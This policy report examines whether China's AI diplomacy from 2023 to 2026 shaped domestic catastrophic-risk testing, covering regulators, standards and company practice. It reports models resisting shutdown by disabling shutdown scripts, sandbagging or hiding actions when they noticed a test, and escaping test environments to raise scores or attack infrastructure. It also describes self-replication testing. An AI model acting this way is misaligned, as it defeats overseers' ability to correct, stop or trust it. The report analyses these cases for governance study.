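# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Action Plan as drivers of domestic safety practice

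## Chinese AI institutions and the meaning of catastrophic-risk testing

On 18 October 2023, China's leader Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. China issued two further statements at the World AI Conference, a state-backed annual event in Shanghai that has doubled as a high-level diplomatic meeting since 2024. These were the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, issued on 4 July 2024, and the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued on 26 July 2025. In all three, China called for testing AI systems for risk. By late 2026, some Chinese companies were testing their own models for the capacity to do serious harm. It is still unclear, and hard to establish, whether the diplomacy helped bring this about.

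None of the three statements binds companies, but in China a text without legal force can still lead many people to act. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) gives the example of "AI+", the leadership's campaign to spread AI through the economy. In its early form, AI+ assigned no duties to any ministry, and the paper calls it a "policy meme". Liaoning Province nonetheless responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. A diplomatic call for testing could influence companies in the same way.

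The Initiative and Action Plan could fail to change domestic safety practice, because companies also respond to other signals. Chinese developers had fairly wide latitude over their policies on severe AI risks, but Singer and Sheehan think they may now hesitate to depart from the party's unwritten norms. A company that hears mostly about rapid adoption might conclude that public talk of catastrophe is unwelcome.

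According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, ethics principles that expert committees under China's science ministry wrote after 2017 shaped some of the Initiative's language. A company policy that resembles the Initiative may therefore draw on those earlier principles rather than on the Initiative itself.

### What a catastrophic-risk test measures

Catastrophic-risk testing means testing whether a model could cause or enable mass harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

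*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes one such test, which measured how well models could identify errors in written protocols for biological experiments and troubleshoot them. The skill is ordinary and useful, but Shanghai AI Lab treats it as a risk because it could also help someone who wants to build a biological weapon but lacks the training to work out why an experiment failed.

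The laboratory sorts results into three zones. Green permits routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. The study covered 18 models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and American companies, and none crossed a red line. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and they wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming anything further.

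The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could copy its own weights, code and runtime environment onto another machine without supervision. They had to observe what the system did, because grading its answers to questions would not have shown whether it could.

### What Chinese law already required before launch

Before the Initiative existed, Chinese regulators were already checking models for things other than catastrophic risk. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft did not include this qualification, as the Library of Congress (2023) summary shows. In practice officials apply the phrase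 to nearly any public chatbot or image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The company submits a self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and opens test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. It may have to retrain the model several times before CAC is satisfied. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing, but licensing seems the better word because officials can delay a launch indefinitely. The process usually takes an estimated two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, and does not cover internal corporate use, non-public research or overseas operations. CAC's running total of filed services was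 796 at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 four months later, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina.

The lawyers all expected political and other content to be at the centre of CAC's own tests, whose details are secret. The national standard that supports the filing points the same way. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025), in *Cybersecurity Technology*, list 31 types of risk:

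| Area | Types of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | subversion of state power, separatism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Rights of others | 7 | defamation, breach of privacy |
| Services with higher safety needs | 2 | inaccurate or unhelpful answers in, say, medical information |

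A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. To pass, the model must give answers free of every listed risk at least 90 percent of the time. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those sampled from a bank of questions it should answer, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

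The list includes promotion of terrorism but does not name help with building a weapon, cyberattacks, or loss of control. A model that corrected every flawed protocol in the biology test would probably lose no marks, since sound laboratory procedures don't fall under listed categories such as subversion or defamation.

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, came a little closer in an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The same sentence also covers malware and biological or chemical weapons. TC260 set no question bank or pass mark for any of these risks. The sentence appeared in a chapter of general provisions, and the 2025 standard, which grew out of that document, has no equivalent chapter.

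Both titles contain the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Safety is roughly protection against accidents and unforeseen problems, and security is protection against deliberate abuse or sabotage. The drafters used "security" in their own English title for the 2025 standard, but translators working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety".

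The choice matters because English-speaking specialists often use "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks. The claim that China tests AI models for safety before launch is true if safety means acceptable content, but it misleads readers who take safety to mean weapons or loss of control. English headlines can also blur this distinction. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a new state-led benchmark prompted by concerns that included data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A rise in Chinese "AI safety" work since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic-risk testing unless it is clear that the testers had those risks in mind.

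### Who can order a test and who can run one

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads China's AI diplomacy and coordinates its own AI work through its Department of Arms Control. It has little control over the companies that would have to do any testing. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 Asia Society briefing, concludes that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home.

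CAC does have power over companies, because it has written most of China's binding AI rules and runs the filing system. It also serves as the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. TC260, which works under CAC, turns the rules into technical standards. For most of the past five years, CAC concentrated on political content. According to Sheehan, CAC and its subordinate bodies have also addressed psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents since about 2024. If China ever makes a test for catastrophic risk a condition of launch, CAC is the agency most likely to impose it.

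The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the ministry whose field includes testing and certification, does part of that work. CAICT also has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT can offer companies testing and certification, but it does not decide whether a model may launch.

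The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership assigned it to coordinate AI policy across ministries, without announcing this publicly. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been listed second, after the CAC, on key AI regulations. Sheehan also heard that the NDRC oversees CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presents abroad as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The NDRC's main concern is growth, so it seems unlikely to push for slow or costly tests.

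The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has the technical skill to test models for severe risks but no power to stop their release. It trains its own models and evaluates those of other developers. The lab continues to update its risk study, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the February 2026 version, added more complex cyberattack scenarios. A red result from the lab would be a strong public warning.

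The Asia Society analysts call this pattern an "expertise-authority gap". They see it in Washington too, and they find no agency in Beijing with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Sheehan warns that outsiders understand the bureaucracy's turf wars poorly, so it is easier to establish each agency's formal duties than to tell which agency prevails in a dispute. Still, judging by formal duties alone, the official route from diplomacy to testing is long, because another agency would have to adopt the foreign ministry's language and a standards body would then have to turn it into a procedure with a pass mark.

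The AI companies involved range from start-ups to large technology companies. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and brought Chinese AI to the world frontier with its R1 model in early 2025. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and MiniMax are also start-ups. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is an e-commerce giant, while ByteDance owns TikTok and Tencent owns WeChat. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as current models. Some of these companies help write the rules they follow. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud arm and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 document.

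Several of the seven release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Z.ai staff and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It explains that once the weights are public, the developer can neither see how people use the model nor take it back, and others can train its safeguards away. An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of the useful testing before release, whereas a company that serves a model only from its own computers can respond to a dangerous discovery after launch.

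### Five levels of practice and what "driven" means

Talk of companies "doing safety testing" can cover anything from a sentence in a policy to a cancelled release. Five levels keep the cases apart:

1. The developer states a principle, for instance in a policy on severe risks.
2. It signs a pledge together with other companies.
3. It runs a test for catastrophic risk.
4. It publishes the result.
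5. It changes a release because of the result.

The levels describe what a developer does itself, so a Shanghai AI Lab test of a DeepSeek model does not raise DeepSeek's level. Companies can also skip levels, since a company may test without having signed anything.

Testing and publishing the results need separate levels because outsiders can reliably see only what is published. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers (the seven above, plus Baidu and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately. The count starts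 in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, so it probably understates recent practice.

The fifth level is the hardest to establish because it includes a causal claim. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax found its M4 model could chain software vulnerabilities, escape a sealed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax also withheld some capabilities from the public version. This would be level five if the finding led to the restriction, but the article links the finding only to an internal effort to harden the company's systems. The article also describes a new DeepSeek policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy belongs at level one until DeepSeek applies it to a model.

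Calling diplomacy a "driver" is also a causal claim. Diplomacy drove a practice if, without it, the practice would have come later, in weaker form, or not at all. The filing system fails this test because it was in force two months before Xi announced the Initiative. A company that begins testing for cyberattack risk in 2026 is harder to judge. Its engineers may have noticed that the model had become good at hacking, or foreign customers may have asked for evidence. If either would have led to the same test at the same time, diplomacy did not drive it, however closely the company's language follows the Action Plan. Diplomacy would still count as a driver if it only brought the test forward by a year or persuaded the company to publish. Process tracing suits this problem because it tests a causal claim about a single case by asking what evidence each rival explanation would have left. If diplomacy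 contributed, a standards drafter might have cited the Action Plan, or an official might have asked a company for results to present at WAIC.

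## What the documents of 2023 to 2026 ask of AI developers

The Global AI Governance Initiative devotes half a sentence to testing. China wrote more about testing in its next two statements, but less about the companies that would have to do it. In July 2026 it addressed leading AI companies directly for the first time, but by then it had dropped the testing clause.

### The Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation, which China hosts for governments that take part in its overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. The text has 11 paragraphs of proposals to other governments, introduced with the words "we would like to suggest the following", and contains no orders to Chinese agencies or companies.

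China then sent the text to the United Nations, whose catalogue lists it as document A/78/565 under the title *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The UN filed the letter under five agenda items, including the treaty that bans biological weapons, although the Initiative does not mention them. Chinese diplomats may have seen a connection, since the sending country normally requests the agenda items. The UN circulates such letters without a vote, and they create no obligations.

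The Global AI Governance Initiative proposes, in its fifth paragraph, "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", along with agile regulation and different rules for different tiers and categories of AI. Under such a system, a translation app might get a light check and a model that can write working cyberattacks a much heavier one. The Initiative does not specify how many levels there should be, what would put a model in the highest one, or who would run the tests.

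The Initiative's next sentence is about "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build AI. They should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Human control is the only item here that concerns a catastrophic risk, and the Initiative gives no method for it. Shanghai AI Lab's self-copying experiment is one way to check for human control. A company could also decide that it has control because its engineers can switch off the servers, and the Initiative would not contradict that.

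The Global AI Governance Initiative also calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, and asks major countries to be careful with military AI. It does not explain what developers should do about either.

### The Declaration

Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the Declaration at the opening of the 2024 conference, where Premier Li Qiang also spoke (Concordia AI, 2024). Its wording resembles a treaty's ("We agree", "We resolve", "We decide"), but it is hard to tell who "we" are. Thome writes in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) that signatories agreed to the text, but the version published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), does not list any, so nobody can hold a particular government or company to it. The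 drafters hope in the last paragraph for "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry around the world.

The later text keeps the Initiative's phrase about a testing system based on risk levels, but calls on countries to build one "in light of their national conditions". This lets each government decide how much testing is enough. A Chinese official could have argued that CAC's filing system, which includes content tests, was already sufficient.

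The Shanghai Declaration addresses companies only later in the text, where it encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", meaning voluntary rules that companies or their trade bodies write for themselves. Of everything in the three statements, this clause comes closest to describing something Chinese companies later did. Five months afterwards, 17 of them made voluntary safety commitments through the AIIA. The timing is consistent with the clause having led to the commitments, but does not show that it did.

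The Declaration also contains a promise to share "policies and practices of AI testing, assessment, certification and regulation" with international organisations and professional institutes. A regulator could keep this promise by explaining how it tests models, without disclosing any model's scores.

The safety section opens with data security and privacy, the only two concerns it singles out as especially important. It then covers hacking, malware, disinformation, and crime and terrorism. It omits the Initiative's demand that developers keep AI under human control. The closest it comes is a phrase about "human decision-making and supervision", in a sentence about using AI tools to manage AI risks.

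### The Action Plan

The Action Plan has 13 points and much more detail, but it is a general call to "all parties". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) with a note that the conference had published it. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken on the job of implementing it.

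The AI+ campaign showed that this need not stop a policy from working. But a province that joined AI+ could hope for a bigger AI industry, while an agency that built a testing system because of the Action Plan would mostly incur costs and annoy some companies.

Three of the points deal with testing or assessment. Under point 9, public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as healthcare, education and transport. This makes the user of a system responsible for assessing it. A hospital would presumably check whether a model recommends wrong doses, but it has little reason to check whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen, and it probably lacks the expertise to do so.

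Point 10 is the main safety point and the longest of the 13. It calls for timely risk assessments, "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", information sharing about risks and threats, and preparation for emergencies. It also covers data security, more interpretable AI and ways to trace misuse. Nearly every sentence begins "We need to", so developers cannot tell which tasks are theirs.

Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another, so the developer does not have to repeat it. The two countries have to agree on what the test measures and what counts as a pass, and each needs to see enough evidence to trust the other's testers. A working platform would therefore put more pressure on developers to show their results than anything else in the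 three statements. However, Point 12 lists the platforms among ways to help developing countries, next to joint laboratories and training programmes, and does not limit them to severe risks, so two governments could build one for medical software without ever discussing weapons.

The Action Plan is vaguer than the Initiative about the dangers themselves. It omits the Initiative's references to terrorists and to human control, apart from the general word "controllability" in its opening paragraphs. The leadership had not abandoned the idea of human control. According to Concordia AI, Li Qiang told the same conference that humanity should always control AI.

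### The testing clauses compared

| Clause | Who must act | Which risks it names | Whether results must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative: testing system | An unspecified "we" | None; "risk levels" without definitions | No |
| Initiative: demands on developers | "R&D entities" | Loss of human control, poor data | No, but others must be able to review, monitor and trace the technology |
| Declaration: testing system and self-discipline | Countries; industry, for its own norms | None in the clause; hacking, malware and disinformation in the next paragraph | No |
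| Declaration: shared practice | An unspecified "we", with international organisations and professional institutes | None | No; only policies and practices |
| Action Plan, point 9 | Public bodies that use AI | None | No |
| Action Plan, point 10 | An unspecified "we" | Data security, "misuse and abuse" | Only information about risks and threats, with no stated recipient |
| Action Plan, point 12 | Leading AI countries | None | Not to the public; recognition would need some sharing between testers |

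Anyone turning these clauses into a catastrophic-risk test would first have to decide what to test for. None of the three English texts contains the words "biological", "chemical" or "nuclear". The clauses on terrorism in the Initiative and the Declaration could cover a biological attack, but they do not specify which model ability to measure, such as the ability to correct a flawed laboratory protocol.

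According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the 2025 conference that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The Action Plan released at the same conference does not mention this risk. By September 2026, China's AI regulator had flagged both biological risk and loss of control, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

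The three texts also lack capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act, for example by stopping the release of a model that can copy itself to another machine. Shanghai AI Lab's red zone works this way. A "risk level" could become a threshold if it were defined, but the drafters left the definition to others.

The texts also contain no duty to publish test results. The Initiative and the Declaration encourage developers to state principles (level one of the five levels of practice) and to agree on voluntary rules (level two). The calls for a testing system point towards level three, although governments could build and run such a system themselves. A company could comply fully with all three documents without reaching level four.

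These gaps limit what we can infer when a company's safety policy uses similar wording. Phrases such as "tiered and category-based" and "under human control" fit almost any safety policy, including one that covers only content. If a company that uses them also tests whether its models help with biological weapons, it must have got the idea for that test somewhere else. The Initiative could still have given the company a reason to test at all, or made such testing easier to justify to its managers.

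### Development, open source and equal access

Safety takes up a modest part of each document. The Initiative has one paragraph on testing and control, and others on sustainable development, national sovereignty, equal rights to AI, and a bigger voice for developing countries. In it, China also objects to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which reads as a complaint about American export controls.

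The Declaration covers development first, in seven paragraphs, and has five on safety. The first seven points of the Action Plan cover opportunities, innovation, industry, infrastructure, open source, data and energy. Point 10, on safety, may be the longest, but it makes up only about a tenth of the text. A company that read the whole plan would probably conclude that China wanted it to spread AI widely, share it with poorer countries, and be reasonably careful while doing so.

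The emphasis on openness could work against testing. The Initiative calls for making AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms" and sets no conditions. It does not say what developers should check before an open-source release, which they cannot reverse.

The Action Plan added some limits. It called for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities" and an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, but did not define "non-sensitive". By July 2026 the official wording was more cautious still. China now encouraged open-source development "in a responsible manner", with respect for "the independent choices of enterprises" and for intellectual property. A company could cite that language to keep a model closed, whether for safety or for profit.

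### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), has four "observations", the second of which is about safety. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated that AI must always be under human control. He also urged countries to oppose the overuse of national security arguments in AI.

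The most discussed phrase, *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, comes near the end, where Xi argued that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against it. The full official English translation includes the phrase as "forestall loss of control", but it is missing from the shorter English account that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

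Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discussed the phrase "loss of control" in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Xi had used similar language about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January, but Arcesati knew of no earlier case in which he applied it to AI specifically. "Controllable" is a much older word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks loss of control here probably does mean AI systems going wrong, but does not find it clear that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way international safety researchers do.

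Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" is another hint. Inherent risks seem to be those that arise inside an AI system, and secondary risks those that come from its use. Arcesati thinks the distinction may reflect concern about flaws in model design. Kristy Loke, in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, similarly sees an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse.

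Two other contributors to that report left Shanghai with rather different impressions. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and he found that AI laboratories largely did not treat loss of control as a priority. Both can be right, since Triolo describes a change among the top leadership and researchers, while Graylin describes what regulators and companies were doing that week.

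Xi did not mention testing. Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China nevertheless expects the speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release, though the speech orders neither. The forecast is plausible because a government that wants early warning needs someone to look for dangerous abilities.

Chinese companies at least hear such speeches. At the conference, their booths were just across the street from where officials spoke. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, told DigiChina that officials there gave policy guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with".

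### The 2026 Chair's Statement

The conference also produced a 15-point Chair's Statement, a format that lets the host speak for a meeting without getting every delegation to agree. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), as posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, lists among the audience the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, the UN secretary-general, and representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. They had little time to influence the statement, because CCTV News had already released the Chinese version, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026), by early afternoon on the first of the conference's four days.

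The statement has stronger domestic backing than its diplomatic form suggests. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list the NDRC and the industry ministry among the conference's organisers, alongside the foreign ministry and the Shanghai government. The NDRC and the industry ministry both have a say in domestic AI regulation.

Four of the 15 points are mainly about safety or misuse, a larger share than in the Action Plan. Point 7 includes the same four systems as Xi's speech: laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. It also repeats several phrases from the Initiative's paragraph on testing, including "agile governance", "tiered and category-based management" and the line about AI always remaining under human control. It does not include the testing and assessment system that appeared right beside those phrases in 2023,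 and no other point includes a call for testing AI models.

The change matters most for open-weight models, because monitoring and emergency response happen mostly after release, when developers can no longer recall the models. But Point 8 does oblige companies in principle to "ensure the safe deployment of frontier models", and they could hardly do that without testing the models first.

Point 9 covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They must have defined decision-making authority and "behavioral boundaries", and someone must be able to trace their actions. The Chinese text has the same two words for "inherent" and "secondary" as Xi's speech, but the English version translates them as "endogenous" and "derived", which hides the connection. In effect, the point calls for agents that are safe by design, as well as safeguards against harm from how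 people use them. A developer could test whether an agent is safe by design by giving it a task and checking whether it stays within its permissions, but the statement doesn't include such a procedure.

### Which companies point 8 addresses

Point 8 addresses developers more directly than anything else in these documents. It warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It therefore calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in research and development, give large language models "necessary guardrails", deploy frontier models safely, and guard against systemic risks. It does not indicate which enterprises it means.

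The warning fits American laboratories well. In the months before the conference, much of the debate about AI and hacking concerned Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. A commentary in China-US Focus described models of this class as powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and national defence, a list close to the one in point 8. The English translation also replaces the plain Chinese word for cybersecurity with "the security of and in the use of ICTs", a phrase from UN negotiations that was presumably meant more for diplomats than for Chinese engineers.

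But the theme of point 8 was also a domestic concern, because Chinese companies were worrying observers in China too. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on the eve of the conference, and Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure had grown in China, especially about the risks from frontier models. On the second day, CnAISDA held a private meeting on how to evaluate these risks, which Tsinghua University reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

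The Chinese wording, 全球领先的人工智能企业, means companies that lead the world in AI, wherever they are. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, published by the state news agency Xinhua, Yao (2026) praises the passage on guardrails as a move from principles towards "more concrete objects and stages". Yao complains elsewhere in the article that a few countries and large technology companies dominate AI, but does not connect this with point 8 or name a company.

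The drafters probably had American laboratories in mind first but were content for the words to apply to Chinese ones too. If they had meant only foreign companies, they could have singled out companies from the countries that dominate AI, as Yao does. Because they didn't, a Chinese company that advertises itself as a world leader cannot easily claim that point 8 is about someone else, and a Chinese regulator could quote it in a meeting with Alibaba or DeepSeek. The company and the regulator could still disagree about which guardrails are "necessary", since the term "guardrails" covers filters that block political questions as well as filters that block requests for malware.

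### What the NDRC and CAC issued at the conference

Two domestic agencies issued their own international plans on 17 July. The NDRC and other departments published an action plan for AI cooperation and development, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Most of its eight parts concern data, computing power, open source, training and the spread of AI applications. The full Chinese text is in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026).

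The seventh part of the NDRC's plan covers safety and seems to be based on point 10 of the Action Plan. It ends with almost the same sentence, about open platforms, best practices and worldwide cooperation on AI safety governance, and keeps the goal of making AI more interpretable, transparent and safe. However, it limits the sharing of threat information to cybersecurity and omits the risk testing and evaluation system. The NDRC, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, therefore picked up the Action Plan's language within a year, but without the clause that mattered most for testing. Because this plan was written for foreign partners, the NDRC could still support testing in domestic policy.

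At the conference's main forum, CAC presented the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The initiative aims to let AI agents from different countries work together. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), it covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) also lists cross-border cooperation on data. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which suggests each country would keep its own rules for agents, including any on testing them.

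China's domestic policy on AI agents came before this round of diplomacy. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported in May that CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had issued guidelines for the use and development of AI agents in China. The guidelines came out two months before point 9 and CAC's initiative, so neither can have prompted them.

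## How agencies and standards bodies took up the call for testing

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, a CAC official proposed that China's standards writers should use it. Gao Lin, who directed CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, was speaking at TC260's Standards Week, which ran from 1 to 4 November 2023. SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, recorded four proposals:

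- use the Initiative as a guide when developing standards
- make it a key part of international exchanges
- organise research and discussion about it at major events
- promote it on various platforms

Only the first could have led to a test, and it did not mention testing. The others were about publicity and diplomacy. Still, Gao's speech is the kind of evidence one would look for if diplomacy affected domestic practice, because CAC, unlike the foreign ministry, oversees TC260.

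CAC posted the full text of the Initiative on its website, on a page dated 18 October, the day Xi announced it. Such quick publication suggests that CAC had probably seen the text in advance and may have helped write it. If so, similarities between the Initiative and CAC's later standards could partly reflect ideas that CAC already had.

### TC260's three frameworks

TC260 followed Gao's first proposal ten months later. On 9 September 2024 it published a general guide to AI risks and how to manage them. According to the introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee wrote it to implement the Initiative and to build consensus on preventing AI risks. TC260 has updated the framework every September since, but the stated reason has changed:

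| Version | Stated reason | Examples of catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | To implement the Initiative | Access to nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge; self-aware AI beyond human control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Rapid advances in AI, with new opportunities and challenges | Spread of nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge; AI self-awareness |
| 3.0, September 2026 | New trends in AI and new safety challenges | Autonomous cyberattacks; models that resist shutdown or deceive testers |

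CAC's notice about version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, connects only version 1.0 with the Initiative. The notice about version 3.0 a year later, republished as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the Initiative with both earlier versions, but not with the new one. CAC presented each update as a response to technology when it came out, and linked version 2.0 to the Initiative only in retrospect. The later credit is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

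The credit for version 1.0 is stronger because TC260 gave it at the time, but CAC had other reasons to want a framework. Geopolitechs notes that CAC has been in no hurry to issue binding laws since its generative AI rules, and that updating the framework annually helps it stay influential. An agency that already wanted to write such a document would still have had good reason to cite the leader's latest initiative.

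TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats some language from China's AI diplomacy. Its fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same four systems as in Xi's conference speech two months earlier. Its fourth principle gives a role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in July 2025. But the four systems may not have come from the conference, since Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that Xi had already called for applying emergency management to AI in April 2025. The fifth principle, like the 2026 Chair's Statement, does not mention testing.

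Version 3.0 is far more specific about danger than any of the diplomatic texts. TC260 describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, and others that noticed they were in a test and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 cites industry reports for these cases and concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. It also wants researchers to work on shared norms for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). None of this detail can have come from the Initiative, and the drafters were evidently following incidents and research.

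They were less specific about tests. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life, and Geopolitechs gives examples such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model. A developer could adopt all of these without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

Two officials whose institutions helped draft version 3.0 discussed testing in a broadcast reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. This is the closest TC260's frameworks come to the "testing and assessment system" that China proposed in 2023. Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology support centre, said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data,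 backdoors in open-source components or the strength of guardrails. Neither official mentioned weapons or loss of control. If China still lacks regular tests of guardrails, which are comparatively easy to check, it seems unlikely to have regular tests for an AI escaping control.

None of the framework's three versions is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says version 2.0 could still preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies, even though it is not mandatory. Companies therefore have reason to read it, and might start testing before they are required to.

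### From the frameworks to technical standards

A framework does not give companies a test they can pass or fail, so TC260 also needed standards with procedures in them. In January 2025 it published a list of the standards it planned to write to implement version 1.0 of the framework. On paper, this connected Xi's announcement to the technical standards without a gap.

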